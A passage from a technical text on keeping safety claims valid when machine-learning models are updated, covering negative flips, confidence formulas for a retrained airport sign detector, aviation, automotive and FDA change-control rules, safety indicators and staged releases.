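A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that flip in this way. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common when developers updated language models. They also occur when developers only add training data. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), retraining from the same starting model on the old and new data together improves overall accuracy but produces many negative flips.

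Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available language models. In five comparisons between similar models from the same family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older models had solved 43 to 125, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8 per cent in every case. These were larger changes than a routine retraining, and a language model is not a sign detector, so the rate will not carry over to other systems. But the results show that a higher average score is not evidence that a new version still succeeds wherever the old one did.

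Predicting which inputs will flip would help testers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says that in classifiers that gain new classes, flips typically occur near the boundary between two answers. Similarly, Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice questions, the old model had usually been less confident about the answers that later flipped. On the programming problems, the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance, and no other signal worked for every task and update. A tester who rechecked only borderline cases would miss many flips.

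An update can also make a network easier to attack without changing any of its test answers. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new model still classifies correctly but that an attacker can now alter to cause an error. Robustness proofs and measured attack rates for the old version therefore don't apply to the new one either.

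### What version 1's record is worth

Suppose version 1 of the airport sign detector detected 15,000 signs without a miss, which supports a miss rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence. The team then retrains the network on more photographs of faded signs. The claims the team can make for version 2 depend on the evidence it adds.

| Evidence for version 2 | Supported claim | Assumptions |
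|---|---|---|
| No new tests | None | None |
| No new tests, but version 2 is certainly no worse | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence | The comparison is certain, and the mix of signs is unchanged |
| No new tests, and the assessor is 90% sure that version 2 is no worse | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 78% confidence | The assessor was also 90% sure that version 1 met its design figure |
| 500 selected old cases, all passed | Version 2 handles those 500 cases | The recordings reproduce what the camera would see |
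| All 15,000 recorded encounters, replayed without a miss | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence | The team did not use the recordings to train or choose version 2, and they still represent real use |
| 3,000 new encounters without a miss | Below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence | The encounters are independent and representative |
| 15,000 new encounters without a miss | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence | The same |

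The 78 per cent comes from a formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for a new version of a driverless car. After n clean encounters with version 1 and m with version 2, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs is

```
confidence = A / (A + B + C)

A = (φ + θ − 1) · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ    both versions just meet the design figure
B = (1 − θ) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ         both versions are just over budget
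C = (1 − φ) · (1 − p)ᵐ           version 1 is almost perfect,
                                 version 2 is just over budget
```

Here φ is the assessor's confidence that version 2 is no worse than version 1, θ is the prior confidence that version 1 meets its design figure ε, and p is the budget. With φ = θ = 0.9, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and n = 15,000, the team needs about 11,100 failure-free encounters with version 2 to return to 95 per cent confidence. If φ is 0.99, it needs none. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 16,400, which is more than the ordinary failure-free rule requires, so it would do better to ignore version 1 and apply that rule.

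The formula can also lower confidence in version 2 when version 1's record improves. With φ at 0.9 and no tests of version 2, raising version 1's clean record from 15,000 encounters to 60,000 lowers the confidence in version 2 from 78 to 28 per cent. A detector that just met the design figure would probably have missed about three signs in 60,000, so the longer clean record suggests that version 1 is almost perfect. In the worst case, version 2 is over budget exactly when version 1 is almost perfect. Few engineers would reason like this, but the result is a reason to be wary of resting a strict claim on the belief that version 2 is "probably no worse".

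Replaying the recordings is cheaper than collecting new ones, and it works well for a sign detector because the alert does not change what the camera has already seen. But the test becomes less reliable when a team reuses the same recordings. If a team trains ten candidates, all exactly at the limit, and their results are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The team can also run both versions side by side on new images. Version 2's error rate cannot exceed version 1's plus the rate at which the two disagree, so people need to check only the disagreements.

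### What the rules allow

In aviation, a retrained network counts as a change to an approved design, and the applicant must show that the new version complies before aircraft use it. EASA expects developers to base in-service data monitoring on the operating domain, and its 2026 conference paper lists performance monitoring and configuration control as part of AI assurance. The draft industry standard covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, so a model that keeps learning cannot be approved under it.

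Carmakers have more freedom. UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe and several other markets, requires them to record software versions and check whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they must return to the approval authority. In the United States, they can release an update without prior approval, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it is defective. ISO 26262 requires developers to manage changes and configurations, as Salako and Muhammad note, but US federal vehicle safety standards do not cover models that learn while the car is in use.

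American medical regulators are, in principle, the most open to models that keep learning in use. But a model that keeps changing never builds up a record. If each version lasts for 1,000 encounters, the failure-free rule cannot support a miss rate below 3 × 10⁻³ for any version. A stricter claim would have to rest on something that stays fixed, such as a verified monitor that limits the model's outputs.

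### Indicators and incident reports

Developers need to know when the assumptions in the fault tree stop being true. UL 4600, the safety case standard for driverless vehicles, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each one is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has support and the developer must reopen the analysis. For the sign detector, the indicators might be these:

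| Assumption in the analysis | Indicator | When to reopen the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | Signs on the airport map that aircraft passed without a detection | 8 misses in 15,000 signs |
| The sun is low behind one sign in 1,000 | Share of encounters with a low sun | The share doubles |
| Misses on successive images are almost independent | Variance in the number of missed images per sign | The variance is clearly above 1.08 |

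At the permitted miss rate, a fleet would average three misses in 15,000 signs and would reach the indicator's threshold of eight only about 1 per cent of the time, so false alarms are rare. If the miss rate tripled, the fleet would reach the threshold within 15,000 signs about two-thirds of the time. A fleet that passes 1,000 signs a day would need roughly two weeks to collect that evidence, which is reasonable for a minor hazard.

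For severe hazards, an indicator on the top event would only count accidents, so it is better to track events lower in the tree. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of a component's hazardous errors, a fleet that records ten uncaught errors will also record about 990 interventions by the monitor. A 10 per cent rise in hazardous errors would be detectable in the number of interventions but not in the number of uncaught errors.

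Incident reports can reveal causes that nobody is measuring. After an incident, the analyst checks whether any cut set in the tree matches what happened. If one does, its estimated probability may be too low. If none does, the tree needs a new branch, and the analyst should look for similar causes elsewhere. The incident also weakens the test record. After a single miss, the sign detector needs about 23,700 encounters in total, rather than 15,000, to support the same claim. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the software version and driving conditions with each decision. Without these records, nobody can tell which version's evidence an incident affects.

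### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for future changes to a model before they make them. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

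- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether people or software will carry them out.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol should state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. Developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. If they intend to reuse that data, the plan should explain how they will avoid tuning the model to it. If a new version fails its test because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the version. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. A plan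 is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). The FDA will consider plans for automatic learning but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what can change.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in use. Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 adds a network that also considers age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 when those data are missing. The team, which includes the manufacturer's staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6 per cent of those with the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the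 others, up from 86.6 per cent. Judging by the published figures, version 2 corrected eight patients' results and got two wrong that version 1 had right.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, detecting more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and clearing more than 80 per cent of the others. Version 2 also could not score more than 10 percentage points below version 1 on either measure. That margin may suit a tool that advises a doctor, but it is 500 times the sign detector's entire failure budget. An aircraft maker could use the same procedure but would need far more test data.

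Generous margins can also let losses add up over successive updates. If each version only had to be no more than 10 points worse than the previous one, three updates could take the detection rate from 41 to 11 per cent. Fixed minimums like Fibresolve's limit the decline, and the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as the latest. Worse models can also pass by chance. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a worse model, 20 updates give a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that this gradual decline, called bio-creep, occurred regularly unless the approval policy limited the total error rate. Policies that did so still approved most of the useful changes. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning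 algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and they often don't when a model needs updating.

### Whether problems come to light in time

There is little published evidence on how to keep the analysis valid after approval. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had change control plans, but this does not show how many faulty updates the plans stop. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses plans to monitor for drift after release, but this does not establish how quickly the monitoring detects drift.

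One alternative is to send doubtful cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 per cent of requests. In the best of three examples, it repaired 29 per cent of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two it brought no clear net gain, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one got right.

Waymo's monitoring took 33 days to detect the first known school bus violation after the release that caused it, and violations continued after the recall. A staged release would limit the harm from such delays. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet expands only as its clean record grows. A rare error takes longer to appear in a small fleet, so as many incidents may occur before anyone notices it. But if engineers then need eight weeks to correct the error, a release to one car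 in 20 exposes the public to a twentieth of the risk of a full release during that time.
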